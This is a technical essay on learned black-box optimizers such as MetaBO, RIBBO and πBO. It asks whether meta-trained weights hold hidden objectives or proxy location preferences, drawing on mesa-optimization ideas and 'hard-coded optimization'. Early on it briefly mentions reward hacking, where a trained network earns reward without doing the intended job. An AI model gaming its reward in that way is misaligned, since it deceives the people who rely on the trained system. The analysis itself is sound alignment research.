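*READY* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and revise reward functions for networks that adjust a hand-written optimizer as it runs. Networks trained with these rewards performed better than those trained with rewards designed by human experts. Some improvement was likely, because the procedure rejects initial candidates that do not beat the human-designed reward. Still, changing the reward was enough to change how well the trained optimizers worked. Huang and colleagues note that few studies have examined the rewards used to train such networks, and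 they warn of reward hacking, where a network earns reward without doing the intended job.

### A deadline in the weights

Chen and colleagues' network receives no count of the queries remaining. It can track the round in its hidden state, but it must learn in training when to stop exploring. On functions with six or more inputs, the learned optimizers began to beat Spearmint, even when Spearmint had the exact settings of the Gaussian process that generated the functions. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the network had learned to exploit more, given the fixed number of queries. Expected improvement looks only one query ahead, so it doesn't adjust for how many remain.

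The drawback is that the deadline is set during training and may not match the number of queries a user can make. Chen and colleagues claim competitive results only up to the training horizon, and they report that training for very long horizons is difficult. An optimizer trained to finish in 100 queries has not been trained to use 300, and it may still be exploring if the user has to stop after 20. TV and colleagues set the horizon at ten queries per input, so their two-input optimizer learned to finish in 20 queries and their six-input optimizer in 60.

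If the budget is an input, as in MetaBO, the user can set it, but the weights still determine how the search changes as the budget runs out.

### A search as a controller

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* separates two things that people call optimization, and the distinction helps in thinking about what these criteria put into an optimizer. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final output. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile's guidance system, gets only one path through the world, and every decision along it matters. A bandit problem is a control problem in this sense because the searcher actually receives each payoff, even though it can return to any option.

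Demski notes that a clever search has to decide what to evaluate next, and that this is a control problem. Each evaluation uses up resources and cannot be undone. Black-box optimization as a whole still looks like selection, since the user wants one good point at the end. Whatever the underlying problem's target, the target of the part that steers the search is to "find that target, quickly".

How much steering a search needs depends on how many queries the optimizer can make. With unlimited queries, it can check every point and return the best. With none, it has to output a point without trying any, and the problem is purely one of control. A learned optimizer limited to 100 queries is in between, so its steering matters a lot.

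This complicates the deflationary argument. The oracle supplies the underlying target, but the training criterion defines "quickly." An optimizer can be trained to find a good point by query 100 or to keep every query's score high, and either goal can stay fixed in its weights while the user changes the oracle. These are goals about how to search, though, and neither implies that the optimizer prefers, say, small learning rates to large ones.

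A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers replied to Demski that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The researcher also tentatively suggested that selection is more worrying, because a selector given a very unfamiliar input still picks something that scores well on its objective, while a controller may stop working. On this view, a learned optimizer that performs badly beyond its training horizon is more likely to have stopped working properly than to be pursuing a target of its own. The researcher had low confidence in the argument, because a controller might also behave coherently across a wide range of inputs.

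### How much can the user take back?

A defender of the deflationary argument can reply that the user could supply these choices too. RIBBO, the sequence model trained on past searches, goes some way towards this, because its user sets a label for the regret still to come. After step t of a T-query search, this regret-to-go is

Rₜ = (y* − yₜ₊₁) + (y* − yₜ₊₂) + … + (y* − y_T)

If the best possible score is 10 and a search returns scores of 4, 7 and 9, the regrets are 6, 3 and 1. The label is the sum of the remaining regrets, so it is 10 before the first query, then 4, then 1, then 0. A user can ask for a worse search by raising the label.

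Song and colleagues found that the total regret of the search correlated with the amount of regret requested. When they kept the label for the next query above zero throughout, the search settled on a worse value. The user can therefore influence the quality of the search, though few users would want to make it worse.

The requested label has to stay within the range covered in training. In one version, the user sets the label to a total at the start, and the procedure subtracts the regret of each query from it. When the label started at zero, the search did well at first, but the label soon became negative, which never happens in training, and performance suffered. When it started at 5, the search began worse but ended better. Song and colleagues therefore keep the latest label at zero and correct the earlier ones.

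Training also fixes what counts as "good". The label is the sum of the regret of every future query, so the user can ask for less total regret but cannot ask the network to count only the best score. The label does not set the schedule of exploration either. With the label held at zero, the standard deviation of the network's distribution over the next query fell from 0.37 at the first evaluation to 0.14 at the 60th and 0.01 at the 150th. This shift from exploring to exploiting came from how the network responded to a growing history.

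Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, study an oracle that returns no scores and only reports which of two points is preferred. They give three example functions, one convex, one nonconvex, and one with a sudden jump. All three increase with distance from the same point, so if lower is better, every comparison has the same result on all three. Any method that uses only comparisons will therefore follow the same path on each function.

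The method estimates the direction that leads most quickly away from points as good as the current one, then moves the opposite way. With d inputs, estimating the direction to accuracy ε takes on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons. The guarantee that the search gets close to the best point depends on assumptions about the preferences, including convexity, that do not come from the oracle.

This result partly supports the deflationary argument, because an ordering of the points is enough to define the best one. But an ordering does not show how much better one point is than another, and the choice of how much risk to take can depend on that. In the earlier example, B had a 1/4 chance of returning 14 when the best score was 10, for an expected improvement of 1. Suppose a third point, C, has a 1/2 chance of returning 11 and otherwise returns something below 10. Its expected improvement is 0.5,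 so B is preferred. If a different scale changes 14 to 11.5 and keeps the other scores the same, B's expected improvement falls to 0.375 and C is preferred, although every comparison between scores has the same answer as before.

An optimizer that receives only comparisons therefore needs some other basis for weighing a small, likely gain against a large, unlikely one. *PABBO* (2025) introduced a learned optimizer of this kind, a transformer that proposes pairs of points for comparison. It learns to choose pairs through reinforcement learning, offline on a distribution of problems, as *Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025) explains. The user's comparisons determine which points are better, but the network learned which pairs are worth comparing from rewards set before the user made any comparisons.

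## Is a learned acquisition function an objective inside the system?

Bayesian optimization involves two searches. The outer search sends points to the oracle and collects their scores. Between queries, the inner search looks for the point with the highest acquisition value, without using the oracle. In a hand-designed optimizer, that value comes from a formula such as expected improvement. If a trained network replaces the formula, the inner search maximizes a function stored in the network's weights. The deflationary argument looks weakest here, because the system is searching for options that score high on something it learned in training, much as a mesa-optimizer does.

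The inner search also evaluates far more points than the outer one. MetaBO, the learned acquisition function of Volpp and colleagues, was tested on Branin, a standard test function with two inputs. To choose each query, the program uses the network to rate 1,000 points spread over the search region and then 1,000 more around each of the five best, about 6,000 in all. Over a run of 30 queries, the network produces about 180,000 ratings, while the oracle returns 30 scores.

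### How MetaBO picks a query

Each round of MetaBO has four steps:

1. The program updates the Gaussian process with the latest score.
2. For each candidate point x, the Gaussian process supplies an expected score μₜ(x) and a standard deviation σₜ(x).
3. The network turns these and three other inputs into a single number, the rating of x.
4. The program sends the candidate with the highest rating to the oracle.

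The rating has the form

αₜ(x) = α_θ(μₜ(x), σₜ(x), x, t, T)

where θ stands for the weights, t is the step number and T is the total budget. The coordinates of the point are therefore among the inputs. Iwata (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Deep Kernel Acquisition Functions for Bayesian Optimization*, lists only the mean and variance when describing MetaBO, but Volpp and colleagues add x on purpose, so that the network can use structure that the training functions share.

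Nobody knows the correct rating of a point, so there are no right answers to train on. Volpp and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The program picks a training function and runs a whole search on it. To try out different choices, it does not always take the candidate with the highest rating, but draws one at random with probability

P(x) = exp(αₜ(x)) / Σ exp(αₜ(x′))

where the sum runs over all candidates x′. After each query, the reward is minus the gap between the best possible score and the best score so far (in some experiments, minus the logarithm of that gap). The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. It needs no gradients of the training functions, unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, so a simulator can supply the scores.

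Ratings of 2 and 1 give two candidates probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do ratings of 102 and 101. Only the differences between ratings matter in training, and only their order matters at test time, so a rating is not a forecast. Geminiani and Klein's network, by contrast, estimates probabilities, which one can check against the facts.

In the most practical test of MetaBO, the network tuned four numbers in a controller to keep a real pendulum upright. Volpp and colleagues trained it in a simple simulation that left out friction, then ran it ten times on the device. It consistently found a working controller in fewer than ten queries. Neither expected improvement nor TAF, an earlier method that reuses Gaussian processes fitted to past tasks, reliably found one within 25 queries.

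### What the coordinates add

A toy experiment by Volpp and colleagues shows what a network can do with coordinates. Each function has a wide bump at 0.2 and a sharp peak somewhere to the right of it:

f(x) = h exp(−(x − 0.2)² / 0.02) + 2 exp(−(x − h)² / 0.0002) − 1

The number h varies from 0.6 to 0.9 and sets both the height of the bump and the position of the peak. The score at 0.2 is almost exactly h − 1, so a score of −0.25 means the peak is at 0.75. MetaBO learned to query a point near 0.2 first and then go to the peak.

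Before the first score, the Gaussian process gives every point the same mean and standard deviation, and t and T are also the same for all candidates, so only the coordinates can explain why the point near 0.2 got the highest rating. The weights therefore contain a strong preference for one location. The function always peaks between 0.6 and 0.9, where it reaches about 1, so that location is never the best one, and the first query is useful only for the information in its score. If the ratings were probabilities of being the optimum, the rating at 0.2 would be zero.

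The same behavior helps little on other functions. Suppose the wide bump were at 0.5. MetaBO would still start near 0.2, because it chooses its first point before the oracle has returned anything. The score there would be about −0.99, which on the training functions would correspond to a peak at 0.01. No training function had its peak there, so training gives little guidance about which point the network would query next.

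In one set of experiments, Volpp and colleagues left out the coordinates and trained on random draws from a Gaussian process with three inputs. On such functions no region is better than another on average, so the coordinates provide little useful information. Leaving them out also let the same network run on functions with four or five inputs. The network did at least as well as expected improvement. But they did not compare versions with and without the coordinates on the same tasks, so their results do not show how much of MetaBO's advantage elsewhere comes from the coordinates.

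Hsieh, Hsieh and Liu (2021), in *Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, designed a learned acquisition function, FSAF, that never receives coordinates. Its inputs are the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation at a point, the best score so far and the fraction of the budget used, so two points with the same mean and standard deviation get the same rating wherever they are. The network can still learn how much weight to give uncertainty, which can indirectly favour some regions. For example, after a first query in the middle of a square, the corners are the most uncertain points because they are farthest away, so a network that rates uncertain points highly will query a corner next. This tendency comes from the shape of the square and the Gaussian process, and it weakens once the corners have scores.

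A network can still fit its training functions too closely when the coordinates are left out. A simpler version of FSAF beat expected improvement on the functions it trained on but did much worse on new ones. Hsieh and colleagues reduced the problem by training several networks together and steering their choices towards those of an existing acquisition function. They also let FSAF adjust its weights on a few similar functions before each test. The final version was the best or among the best on all their test functions. It also did better than a pre-trained MetaBO, but that network had trained on smooth Gaussian-process functions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of coordinates.

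Iwata does the opposite, keeping the acquisition formula fixed and training the surrogate. Reinforcement learning adjusts the kernel, the part of the Gaussian process that determines how similar two points are. Before any score arrives, all points still tie because the kernel gives each of them the same variance. After the first score, the learned similarities determine which other points become more attractive. The kernel is trained to reduce the gap between the best possible score and the best one found, so it has to produce good searches but not accurate forecasts. Training can therefore shape the search through the surrogate even though a person wrote the acquisition formula.

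### A hand-written search with a learned objective

Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of design "hard-coded optimization", in which "the learned algorithm provides only the objective function and not the optimization algorithm". They suggest that it might make learned systems safer.

A strong built-in search leaves less for a hidden, learned search to do. MetaBO is a good example. Its network is small, with four hidden layers of 200 units, and it rates each candidate separately, so the hand-written program has to compare them.

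The other reason is control over the objective. In a network that learned both its search and its objective, it may be hard to tell which weights represent the objective. In MetaBO, the objective is the network's output, so an engineer can hold the mean, standard deviation and step number fixed, vary the coordinates, and plot the ratings over the whole search region. For a function with two inputs, this plot would be a map of the network's location preferences, which she could draw before making any queries.

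Hubinger and colleagues also consider training the objective directly, for example by training a model to predict the base objective and feeding its predictions to a powerful hand-written search. This training penalizes a wrong prediction even if it leads to good behaviour. MetaBO's training rewards good queries rather than accurate ratings, so any ratings that lead to good queries are acceptable, and many different sets of ratings can put the same point first. Geminiani and Klein's approach is closer to the example because their network learns to predict which candidate is best. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that even a directly trained objective is "underdetermined off-distribution", because the training data don't determine what the model will output for unfamiliar inputs.

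MetaBO's network alone is not an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because it runs no search. The network and the search program together seem to qualify, because the function α_θ is explicit, the program searches for points that score high on it, and the weights are fixed before the system receives the task. This is a problem for the third step of the deflationary argument, that the weights contain only expectations and a way of searching.

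But classical Bayesian optimization also maximizes an explicit function that exists before the task does. Few people would conclude that a package like Spearmint has a goal of its own, because expected improvement is just a means of finding high scores. An inner objective is therefore not enough to refute the deflationary argument. The important question is whether maximizing that objective still helps to find high scores on unfamiliar functions. We can expect this of expected improvement because, if the surrogate is right, the formula gives the average gain from the next query. For a learned rating, the reason to expect it is that maximizing the rating worked on the training functions.

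### Do the scores eventually outweigh the weights?

A defender of the deflationary argument can reply that the rating is only instrumental. The program recomputes it every round from the oracle's answers, and the weights have less influence as those answers accumulate.

The program does recompute MetaBO's ratings in every round. But this alone does not guarantee that a location preference loses its influence. Suppose a network has learned the rating

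α(x) = μ(x) + 2σ(x) + b(x)

where b(x) is a bonus for points in the right half of the search region. Before any scores, μ is 0 and σ is 1 everywhere. With a bonus of 1, the rating is 3 on the right and 2 on the left, so the optimizer starts on the right. Suppose the scores there turn out to be about 0 and σ falls to 0.1, while nothing changes on the left. The rating on the right is now 0 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, and the optimizer moves to the left.

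With a bonus of 3, the rating on the right falls only to 3.2. Even if σ reaches zero, it stays at 3, which is still more than 2. The optimizer never queries the left half, however many disappointing scores it gets, so it never finds out whether the left half is better. If the best point was always on the right in training, training had no reason to reduce the bonus. (A mistaken expectation inside the Gaussian process would behave differently, since scores replace it at the points where they arrive.)

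MetaBO also receives the step number, so it could learn to reduce such a bonus late in the search. The preference would then fade with time, but at the same rate whether or not the scores supported it.

Volpp and colleagues tested a hand-built rule that contains an explicit location bonus. It rates each point by

w G(x) + (1 − w)(μ(x) + 2σ(x))

where G is high in places where the best points of 50 training functions were. They tried ten constant values of w between 0 and 1, and also a schedule that lowered w steadily from 1 to 0 during the search. On all three test functions, a constant weight worked best: 0.22 on two of them and 0.11 on the third. A location preference can therefore be worth keeping for a whole search of 30 queries. The test functions were small shifts and rescalings of the ones behind G, however, so the preferred locations were good ones. Volpp and colleagues also chose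 w on the test functions themselves, which flatters the rule.

MetaBO still did better than this rule. It also tended to score worse than TAF at first and better later. Volpp and colleagues take this as a sign that it uses early queries to identify the function it is optimizing. If so, its location preferences are at least partly instrumental, as in the toy experiment.

Results on unfamiliar functions are more mixed. Volpp and colleagues trained MetaBO on simulated pendulums with masses and lengths between 75 and 125 percent of the real ones. When they tested it on pendulums with values drawn from 50 to 70 percent, or from lower ranges, MetaBO failed to reach the target within 30 queries. A location preference that did not fade could cause this. But Volpp and colleagues point out that short, light pendulums are much harder to stabilize, and that alone may explain the failure.

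NAF+, a descendant of MetaBO, offers a closer test. Liao, Belo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, built it to adapt interfaces, such as a virtual-reality keyboard, to individual users. It rates a fixed grid of designs and receives the mean and standard deviation for every design in a fixed order, so a design's position in that order can identify it just as its coordinates would.

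In one simulation, each function was a weighted sum of two smooth hills, centred around (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) in training. For the test, Liao and colleagues moved the centres to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). A version that relied on the learned ratings alone made no significant progress in 20 queries. We would expect this result if the network had a location preference that scores could not overcome. However, Liao and colleagues write that this version had no additional Gaussian process for the new function. If that means the surrogate was never updated, the network received no information from the scores, and its failure would not be evidence for or against a location preference.

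The full version of NAF+ has a safeguard against unfamiliar users. A second network predicts the score of each design for a typical user, and the program calculates how surprising the actual score is, as a p-value. Let p̄ be the average p-value so far. If p̄ is below 0.1, expected improvement gets the weight

λ = (0.1 − p̄) / 0.1

and the learned rating gets the rest. At p̄ = 0.05, each has a weight of one half. The learned rating keeps full control for the first three queries. With this safeguard, NAF+ started badly on the shifted functions but gradually caught up with the other methods. Here the learned preferences do lose influence when the scores contradict them, but only because the designers added a rule for it.

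### Optimizers without an inner maximization

The recurrent network of Chen and colleagues outputs the next query directly, so there are no ratings for an inner search to maximize.

Other designs are harder to classify. Geminiani and Klein describe FIBO (2025), which learns a probability distribution over the location of the optimum and draws its queries from that distribution. Every location therefore has a probability density, but no program searches for the highest one. Geminiani and Klein's own method still picks a maximum, but only from a finite set of candidates. Speed is a common reason for such designs. In batch optimization, their method proposed points ten to a thousand times faster than methods based on Gaussian processes.

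MetaBO therefore fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer with an objective more clearly than the recurrent network does. The recurrent network's location preferences may be just as strong. For example, it starts every search at the same point. But its preferences are harder to find because there is no rating to plot.

A recurrent policy's preferences are harder to separate from its expectations, because the same weights handle both its forecasts and its choices. The two can be separated when a trained network has a distinct learned rule for choosing queries. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) describes a comparison that keeps such a network's forecasts and replaces its learned rule with expected improvement, so any difference between the two versions must come from the rule.

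### When a surrogate replaces the oracle

Offline optimization is used when there is no oracle to query. For example, a chemist may have a table of past measurements but be unable to make new ones before she has to choose a compound. She can train a model on the table and search for the compound with the highest predicted score.

The deflationary argument does not apply to this case, because its second step is false. No function arrives through an oracle at test time. The search maximizes the trained model itself, so the objective is entirely in the weights. This is hard-coded optimization in its purest form, and the warning about unfamiliar inputs matters most here. Write the model's prediction as

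f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x)

where f(x) is the true score and e(x) is the error. A search for high values of f̂ favours points where f is high, but also points where e is high. Suppose 1,000 compounds all have a true score of 0, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 3.2 on average, for a compound whose true score is 0. With only ten compounds, it would be about 1.5. A more thorough search leads to a bigger disappointment, although the model is equally accurate in both cases.

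Bayesian optimization makes the same kind of mistake, but querying the oracle can correct it. When the point with the inflated prediction scores 0, the surrogate updates and the point becomes less attractive. But between queries, the inner search runs without correction, much like a short offline optimization. Querying in batches makes these intervals longer.

The two settings also call for opposite attitudes to uncertainty. In the earlier example of expected improvement, one candidate had an expected score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other had 9 and 3. A searcher who can make more queries might rate them by μ + 2σ, which gives 12 and 15, and try the second. A chemist who has to commit to one compound might use μ − 2σ, which gives 8 and 3, and choose the first.

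A rating trained for choosing queries can therefore be a bad guide to a final choice. In the toy experiment with the bump and the peak, MetaBO initially rates a point near 0.2 highest. That point is an excellent first query because it reveals where the peak is, but as a final answer it would score about −0.1 at best, when a score of about 1 was available.

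## Can expectations about good points act as a preference for evaluating them?

A black-box optimizer usually returns the best point it has queried. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, adopts this rule when he analyses expected improvement, because an untested point can be an unreliable choice. The rule leads to the main reply to the deflationary argument, which is that the optimizer cannot return a point it never queries, however good that point is. The weights help determine which points the oracle receives to score.

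Suppose a company interviews only graduates of two universities and hires whoever does best. The interviews may be fair, but the company will never hire anyone else. It can't detect this problem from the interview scores, because it has no scores for the people it did not invite.

Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization*, make this point precise. They describe an optimizer by a probability distribution for its first query and a rule that turns the queries and scores so far into a distribution for the next one. They prove, and check with the proof-verification program Lean, that if two functions f and g agree everywhere in a region E, then any sequence of queries inside E is equally likely on both. For example, if E is the left half of the search region and g has a high peak on the right that f lacks, the peak has no effect on what the optimizer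 does until it first queries a point on the right.

A defender of the deflationary argument can accept all of this and still say that the optimizer only follows a forecast of where good points are, just as someone who has lost her keys checks her coat first because they are usually there. So the disagreement is about what the optimizer does after a disappointing score.

### How a proxy preference forms

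A search bias is a tendency to query some regions more often than the scores can explain. It is a proxy preference if it favours a feature that was correlated with high scores in meta-training but may not be later. For example, if good points in training tend to be central, cheap or conventional, the network learns to query such points first.

The training functions of TV and colleagues could have produced a preference for central points. Each function was a sum of smooth bumps, and its best point was very close to the centre of one of them. For functions with two inputs, they drew the centres between −2 and 2 on each axis, but in the tests the search started anywhere between −4 and 4. The training peaks therefore came from a square that covers only a quarter of the test region. With six inputs, the centres lay between −3 and 3 on each axis, a range that covers about 18 percent of the test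 region.

A network trained on these functions gains little from exploring the outer part, except that the scores there can help it locate bumps further in. It can also learn to move inward on its second query, before the scores affect its choices.

The tests could easily have missed such a habit. TV and colleagues used four standard functions, among others, that in their usual form all have their best point in the central square, two of them exactly at the origin. A network that had only learned to go to the middle would have done well on these four.

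People have also built a preference for the centre into optimizers on purpose. Bayesian optimization tends to spend many queries at the boundary when there are many inputs. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) describes several methods that counteract this, such as a kernel that expands the centre of the search region and shrinks the edges. A network that learns from the search histories of such methods could pick up the same preference, even if the training functions did not favour the centre.

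Other features can enter through the choice of training data. Suppose a chemist trains an optimizer on simulators fitted to her laboratory's past experiments. If her colleagues spent most of their time refining cheap compounds, the best recorded yields will belong to cheap compounds, and the optimizer will learn to query those first. It can learn to favour conventional settings in the same way. Hvarfner and colleagues mention that many users of Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, know that its best learning rate is often around 0.001. An optimizer trained on tuning records would probably learn this too. It would then need fewer queries to tune ordinary networks, but would waste some when tuning an unusual one.

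Meta-training may even reward a network for continuing to search a region despite bad scores there. If every training function has its best point in the centre, a network that leaves the centre after a few bad scores wastes queries and does worse than one that stays.

### Two optimizers with the same first query

An expectation and a preference can lead to the same first query and then to different ones. Suppose, for example, that the best score so far is 0.5 and the unqueried points lie in two regions, A and B. The standard deviation is 0.1 at each unqueried point.

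Optimizer P uses expected improvement. It has learned to expect a score of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B. The usual formula gives

A: z = (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 1, so EI = 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.242 ≈ 0.108

B: z = (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.1 = −2, so EI = −0.2 × 0.0228 + 0.1 × 0.0540 ≈ 0.001

Optimizer Q expects 0.5 everywhere, so z = 0 and its expected improvement is 0.1 × 0.399 ≈ 0.040 in both regions. But Q's learned rating adds a bonus of 0.068 to every point in A, which brings the rating there to 0.108 as well.

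Both optimizers query a point in A, and the score is 0.2. Suppose the scores are noiseless, any two points in A have a correlation of 0.9, and scores in A carry no information about B. The expected score of another point in A then changes by 0.9 times the difference between the actual and the expected score:

P: 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.24

Q: 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.23

The standard deviation in A falls to 0.1 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.044. Both expectations are now about six standard deviations below the best score, so the expected improvement in A is practically zero for both P and Q.

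| | P in A | P in B | Q in A | Q in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before the first query | 0.108 | 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.040 |
| Expected score after the 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Expected improvement after the 0.2 | about 0 | 0.001 | about 0 | 0.040 |
| Bonus | none | none | 0.068 | none |
| New rating | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.040 |

P moves to B, although it expects little there. Q stays in A, although it expects 0.23 there and 0.50 in B. Q even expects slightly less in A than P does.

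More bad scores will not change this, as with the larger bonus in the earlier example of a learned rating. Q's rating in A cannot fall below 0.068, while its rating in B remains at 0.040. If Q finds a point in A that beats 0.5, the rating in B drops further because the score to beat is now higher.

The form of the preference matters too. Suppose Q multiplied the expected improvement in A by 2.7 instead of adding a bonus. The first ratings would again be 0.108 and 0.040. After the bad score, however, the expected improvement in A is almost zero, and multiplying it by 2.7 leaves it almost zero, so Q would move to B just as P does.

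P may also stay in A longer. The correlation of 0.9 is an expectation about the function, and training can put a different one in P's weights. If P instead expects any two points in A to have a correlation of only 0.1, a score of 0.2 lowers its expectation for the next point to 0.56, and P stays. If every further score in A is also 0.2, P makes 25 queries there before it moves to B. In a search limited to 20 queries, it would never leave A, even though it has no bonus for staying.

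### When do the scores overrule a prior?

A theorem named after Aimo Törn and Antanas Žilinskas describes what an optimizer must do to recover from any mistaken expectation. Suppose an optimizer can make unlimited queries in a closed and bounded region. Its best score approaches the maximum of every continuous function if and only if its queries always become dense, meaning that every part of the region, however small, eventually contains a query.

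Žilinskas (1992), in *On convergence of algorithms for broad classes of objective functions*, gives the idea behind the proof. If the queries on some function f are not dense, they leave a gap. Let c be the centre of the gap and r its radius, and add a spike of height H there:

g(x) = f(x) + H max(0, 1 − |x − c| / r)

The new function g is continuous and equals f at every query, so the optimizer gets the same scores and makes the same queries on g as on f. But if H is large enough, the best point of g is inside the gap, and the optimizer never gets near it. Conversely, if the queries are dense, some of them come arbitrarily close to the best point, and by continuity their scores come arbitrarily close to the best score. Serré and colleagues used Lean to verify a version of the theorem for optimizers that make random choices.

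Optimizer Q fails this test because it never queries B. On some functions it will miss the best point no matter how long it runs.

Žilinskas stresses that the theorem's density requirement applies only when no limit on how fast the score can change is known in advance. Suppose the score is known to change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the best score so far is 0.5 and some point scores 0.2, nothing within 0.3 of that point can beat the best score, so the optimizer can safely skip that region. He adds that an algorithm with parameters is oriented, perhaps implicitly, towards a smaller class of functions. One could describe the weights of a learned optimizer in the same way. They make it efficient on functions like those in training, and in return there may be other functions on which it never succeeds.

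For expected improvement, Bull shows that the answer depends on whether the prior stays fixed. He considers Gaussian-process priors that treat all locations alike, and functions that are smooth enough for the prior. With a fixed prior, expected improvement converges to the best value on every such function, even those the prior makes very unlikely. Roughly speaking, the uncertainty near old queries shrinks towards zero, while a neglected region keeps some uncertainty and therefore some expected improvement, so it eventually gets the highest rating.

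This can take many queries. For the smoother functions, Bull's upper limit on the error after n queries shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With six inputs, halving that limit takes 64 times as many queries.

In practice, programs usually estimate some of the prior's parameters from the scores as the search goes on, including how much the function varies overall. Bull proves that with standard estimates, expected improvement may never converge. On some smooth functions, it is almost certain to remain a fixed distance from the best value forever.

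The problem comes from the estimated variance. The usual estimate is R²/n, where R² measures the variation in the scores so far and n is the number of queries. R² cannot exceed a fixed limit for a given function, so the estimate shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the optimizer assigns too little uncertainty to points it has never queried. Bull gives an example of a function that causes this, which has some flat stretches but which he considers reasonable to optimize. His main repair is to use R² without dividing by n, and to ensure that the optimizer still explores everywhere if all its scores are equal. This restores essentially the same rate of convergence as a fixed prior.

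This result complicates the comparison between P and Q. The optimizer in Bull's example has no bonus for any location and follows the scores at every step, but it can still ignore the best region forever because it draws the wrong conclusion from them. Replacing every learned bonus with an honest expectation would therefore not guarantee that an optimizer eventually looks everywhere.

Learned optimizers also lack most of the structure that such proofs rely on. A recurrent network has no explicit uncertainty estimate that must stay positive in regions it neglects, and it is trained to do well only over a limited number of queries. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) lists important questions about convergence as open even for the hand-written formula.

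### What does a limited number of queries change?

Convergence theorems describe what happens in the long run. An optimizer could make its first million queries in A and still satisfy the theorem of Törn and Žilinskas, as long as it searched everywhere afterwards. Such an optimizer would not help a user who can make only 100 queries.

Bull uses a simple argument to show how little any optimizer can guarantee with a limited number of queries. Suppose a function is flat except for one narrow peak, which could be in any of 200 separate places. With 100 queries, the optimizer can check at most 100 of them. If the peak is in one of the others, every score is the same as on a completely flat function, so the scores do not help the optimizer decide which places to check.

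More inputs make the problem worse. TV and colleagues gave their six-input optimizer 60 queries. Splitting each input's range in half produces 2⁶ = 64 boxes, so the optimizer cannot query a point in every box.

Adding some random queries helps, but it can take many steps for one to land in a given region. Bull analyses optimizers that query a random point with a small probability ε at each step, which makes the queries dense in the long run. If ε = 0.1 and B occupies a tenth of the search region, however, the chance of a random query in B is 0.01 at each step, and the chance that 100 steps include none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

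However, neglecting a region can be sensible. Törn says in *Elements of Global Optimization Methods* that a search must spread some of its points over the whole search region because nobody knows where the best point is. Meta-training provides information about where it is likely to be. If the best points in training were nearly always in A and the new function resembles the training functions, it makes sense to use most of the queries in A.

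This weakens the reply to the deflationary argument. A point the optimizer never queries cannot win, but with a small budget any optimizer, even one that picks points at random, leaves almost all points unqueried. To establish that the weights contain something like a preference, a critic has to show that the optimizer, like Q, neglects a region when its own scores give it a good reason to look there.

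### Priors that fade on purpose

Bull's theorem covers priors that treat all locations alike, so it does not apply directly to an optimizer like P, which expects more from A than from B. Hvarfner and colleagues designed πBO for users who have expectations of this kind. The user writes down a function π(x), which is high where she thinks the best point is likely to be and never zero. At step n, the program queries the point with the highest value of

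α(x) π(x)^(β/n)

where α is an ordinary acquisition function such as expected improvement, and β expresses how confident the user is. As n grows, the exponent approaches zero and the weight on every point approaches 1.

Suppose π is 100 times as high at the user's favourite point as at her least favourite, and β is 10. At step 10, the least favourite point needs 100 times the favourite's expected improvement to be chosen over it. The factor falls to 10 at step 20 and about 1.6 at step 100.

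Hvarfner and colleagues prove that, with expected improvement and fixed kernel parameters, the worst-case loss after n steps is at most

(max π / min π)^(β/n)

times the loss of ordinary expected improvement. In the example, a completely wrong π could therefore make the worst case at most 1.6 times as bad at step 100. In the long run, it makes no difference.

They also tested πBO with deliberately wrong priors, narrowly peaked in the worst part of the search region. The tasks were a standard test function with two inputs and two simulated tuning problems with six and eight inputs. πBO did much worse at first, since it also draws its initial points from the prior, but over 100 steps it recovered to about the same regret as Spearmint. This comparison slightly favours πBO, because Spearmint also had to try the wrong prior's peak at the start. With priors that pointed roughly to the right place,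 πBO got up to ten times closer to the optimum than Spearmint.

Good priors can help a lot when queries are few. Hvarfner and colleagues used πBO to tune an image classifier, with the publicly available default settings as the prior. After four steps, πBO had done better than Bayesian optimization without a prior did after 50.

Hvarfner and colleagues report that BOPrO, an earlier method, can recover from misleading priors, but they found no such evidence for BOWS, which stretches the regions that the user favours and shrinks the rest. The crudest approach is to exclude regions thought to be unpromising from the search. If the prior is wrong about those regions, the optimizer can't correct the mistake because it never evaluates points there.

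πBO also shows how thin the line between an expectation and a preference can be. Officially, π is a belief, namely the probability that a point is the best one. But Hvarfner and colleagues point out that some users may only want solutions close to their prior, and that a high β would give them what they want. With β = 100 and 100 steps, the least favourite point in the example still needs 100 times the expected improvement at the very end, so the search may never leave the user's favourite area. They warn that πBO could then reinforce the user's beliefs by finding improvements only where she already expected them. The formula is the same whether she believes that the best point is nearby or simply wants a nearby point.

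A user of πBO can at least read π and β and change them before the search, whereas a recurrent network has neither.

### Do learned optimizers still work when the best point moves?

The most direct test would move the best point and change nothing else, by replacing a function f on which the optimizer does well with f(x − s), the same function shifted by s. If the peak stays well inside the search region, an optimizer without location preferences should do about equally well on both. The simulated test of NAF+ on shifted hills comes fairly close to this, but its result is hard to interpret.

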